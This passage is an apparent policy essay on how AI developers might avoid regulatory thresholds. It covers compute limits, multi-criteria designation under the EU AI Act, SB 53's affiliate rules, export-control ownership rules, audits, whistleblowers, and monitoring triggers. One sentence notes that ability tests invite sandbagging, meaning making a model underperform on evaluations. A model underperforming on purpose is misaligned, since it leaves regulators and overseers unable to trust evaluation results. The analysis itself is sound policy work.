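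A clause for a compute threshold might disregard any arrangement if avoiding the threshold is one of its main purposes and the model's dangerous abilities stay largely unchanged. A developer could still train a smaller, weaker model, but the clause would cover one that secretly trained a large model and sold a distilled copy to escape the law. It would be harder to apply to a developer that distils models to save money and also likes the legal result. A regulator would need the company's internal plans to separate the two motives, and company lawyers would soon make sure that those plans mentioned only the savings.

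### Several criteria and the power to designate

A law with several criteria can apply to models that meet all of them or to models that meet any of them. The American chip rule of 2022 covered only chips that reached two thresholds, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing just the links between chips. Suppose a law sets thresholds for training compute, ability-test scores and user numbers, and that getting below them would cost a developer $2 million, $4 million and $6 million respectively. If the law covers only models above all three thresholds, the developer can escape by getting below the first, for $2 million. If it covers models above any one of them, the developer must get below all three, which costs $12 million. A developer facing compliance costs of $5 million would therefore avoid the first version and comply with the second.

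The stricter version would also cover more models that are harmless, such as a weak but popular chatbot. Heim and Koessler would combine compute with ability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. They would keep compute as the first filter because officials can know it before a model exists. An ability test also gives developers a reason to *sandbag*, which means making a model underperform on the test.

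The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold but also lets the European Commission designate models below it. The Commission's *Article 51* allows it to do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list of factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute, and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

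A developer just below the threshold may respond by revealing little about what its model can do, because the Commission can't designate a model it knows nothing about. Providers can also contest the Commission's decisions. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and the provider may argue at the same time that the model is exceptionally safe. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Honest companies need these protections against mistakes, but a company with many lawyers can use them to occupy a small office's staff.

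### Duties that rise gradually

In the compute-threshold model, when a $5 million duty applied in full at the limit, developers that had planned to exceed the limit by up to 26% cut back to it. If the duty instead rises evenly from zero at the limit to $5 million at twice the limit, each extra unit of compute in that range costs about 3% more. Developers that planned to exceed the limit by up to 3% then cut back to it, and those that planned larger models, up to twice the limit, trim them by about 3%.

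The drawback is weaker duties just above the limit. Some duties are also hard to divide, since half a safety test may find nothing. A legislature could use five steps of $1 million each, but developers that had planned to exceed a step by up to about a tenth would then cluster below it. Several small clusters do less harm than one large one if the duties developers avoid at each step are minor.

### Rules on corporate groups

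A company can avoid a rule that depends on its size or identity by splitting itself up. SB 53 counters this by adding an AI developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A group with $600 million in revenue therefore can't get below the $500 million threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that earns $50 million. It could still sell the laboratory to friendly investors and keep its influence through contracts.

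American export controls had a larger gap of this kind. The *Entity List* names foreign companies and organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. It used to cover legally separate subsidiaries only if officials listed them too, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until officials listed it. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company in which listed owners together hold at least 50%. A joint venture in which two listed companies each hold 30% would therefore fall under the rule.

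An obvious response is to cut the stake to 49% and keep control through board seats or a friendly shareholder. The bureau anticipated this and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping directors as a warning that requires further checks. It also kept its power to list individual companies that fall below the 50% limit. It chose 50% because exporters already used that figure for financial sanctions, but it invited comments on a lower limit.

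The burden falls on honest exporters, who can no longer rely on a list of names. They have to find out who owns each customer, often in countries where ownership records are poor, and they are liable for mistakes even if they act in good faith.

The rule isn't currently in force. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the government suspended it for a year from 10 November. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in exchange to suspend its new export controls on rare earths. Closing the loophole had given Washington a concession to offer in negotiations with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade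 truce between the two countries.

### Audits, whistleblowers and advance reports

*Independent audits* make false reports riskier, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. AI auditing could copy this design, but rechecking an audit of a secret model would be harder than rechecking a chimney reading, and few people are qualified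 to do it.

*Whistleblower protection* helps regulators learn about conduct that leaves no public evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Protecting reports of danger matters for avoidance because an employee may know that a redesign is dangerous without being able to name a law it breaks. A developer could respond by giving such work to contractors, whom this protection doesn't cover, or by dividing information so that nobody sees the whole plan.

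Protecting whistleblowers may also do less than rewarding them. In a 2010 study of American corporate fraud, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such share. But rewards would also bring in more weak or malicious reports, which officials would have to read.

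*Advance reporting* requires companies or their advisers to describe a new arrangement when they start using it. Britain has required promoters of certain tax schemes to do this since 2004, which lets officials close a loophole before many people have used it. The National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had still disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. The duty had sped up the government's response but had not stopped new schemes from appearing. Some promoters argued that their schemes fell outside the reporting rules, so a law that requires AI developers to report "novel" ways of staying below a threshold should define the term with examples. If the definition is too broad, cautious developers will report every routine change, making it harder for officials to find the few reports that matter.

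### Powers to revise AI thresholds

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, usually within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the article sets no deadline for a decision.

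As of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission had not used this power to change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

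People who agree that the threshold is outdated may want different changes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Raising it to 10^26 would have removed the presumption from some of the strongest models of 2026, since Anthropic trained several frontier models with less compute. The Commission could still have designated them individually.

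California's SB 53 sets a timetable for reviewing its definitions but gives no agency comparable power to change them, so only the legislature can. As signed in 2025, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A law that gave an agency the power to change the threshold, and a fixed date by which to change it or publish its reasons for keeping it, would work better than either existing law.

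### Monitoring after adoption

Regulators should choose their warning signs before a rule takes effect, for two reasons. They need figures from before the rule for comparison, and officials who have defended a rule in public will be tempted to explain away bad news. The choice should include the finding that starts a review. These triggers are illustrations:

| Warning sign | Finding that triggers a review |
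|---|---|
| Bunching below a compute limit | At least 28 models fall within a factor of two of the limit, and three-quarters of them are below it |
| Traffic to services that ignore an age rule | The leakage rate passes 50%, if an unregulated use does twice as much harm |
| Claims to an exemption | Twice as many companies claim it as the drafters forecast |

A trigger should start a review rather than change the rule automatically. If an agency watches ten independent signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Even a true alarm may not justify a stricter rule, so when bunching prompts a review, the agency should assess how much harm the bunched models could do.

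Companies may also adapt to a published trigger, for example by stopping when two-thirds of models near the limit are below it. No single developer controls that share, but one large company could control its own claims to an exemption. The agency could publish the signs and give the exact numbers to an auditor, who would later confirm that officials hadn't changed them. Monitoring is also expensive for developers, including the many that never come near a limit, if they have to count their training operations in a standard way. Requiring exact counts only above, say, a tenth of the threshold would spare most of them.

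### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

Rules that officials can easily tighten are often easy to loosen too. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026 for some uses and August 2027 for others. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

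Supporters argued that without the changes, companies would have had to spend money on compliance and might have had to redo the work when the technical standards appeared. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for these standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and many countries were slow to appoint the authorities that would check compliance. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* set out the official reasons for the changes. In its proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission also acknowledged that it was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

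More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also lobbied for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, then proposed the postponement in November. It may have been responding to the lobbying, or officials may have slowly accepted that the standards would be late. One piece of evidence for the lobbying explanation is that the delay also covers the duty of public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. That assessment relies more on a questionnaire from the Commission's AI Office than on technical standards.

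The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A supplier that launches six hiring tools a year can therefore put eight more on the market during the extra 16 months, and has a reason to avoid redesigning them afterwards. Legislators could have removed this advantage by postponing the duties without moving the cut-off for exempt systems.

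The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators fixed the dates instead, which removed one opportunity for strategic delay. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards and could have gained time by slowing the work.

The amendment relaxed some rules but also banned AI "nudification" apps. It lets the Commission reduce duties for products that other EU laws already cover, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A similar condition could apply to every revision, so that an agency raising a threshold would have to publish evidence as strong as it would need to lower one.

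### When to leave a gap open

Closing a loophole prevents less harm if some companies respond by causing the same harm another way. Suppose that ten developers use a loophole, each causing $3 million of expected harm a year, and that closing it would cost 40 honest developers $500,000 each, or $20 million in total. If all ten stopped causing the harm, the repair would prevent $30 million of harm a year and be worthwhile. If five of them moved the same work to a country without the rule, it would prevent only $15 million, which is less than it costs.

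Drafters who leave a gap for this reason should record the estimate and add a matching indicator to the monitoring plan. In this example, the repair would become worthwhile if more than about 13 developers used the loophole, assuming half would still move abroad and the cost to honest developers stayed the same.
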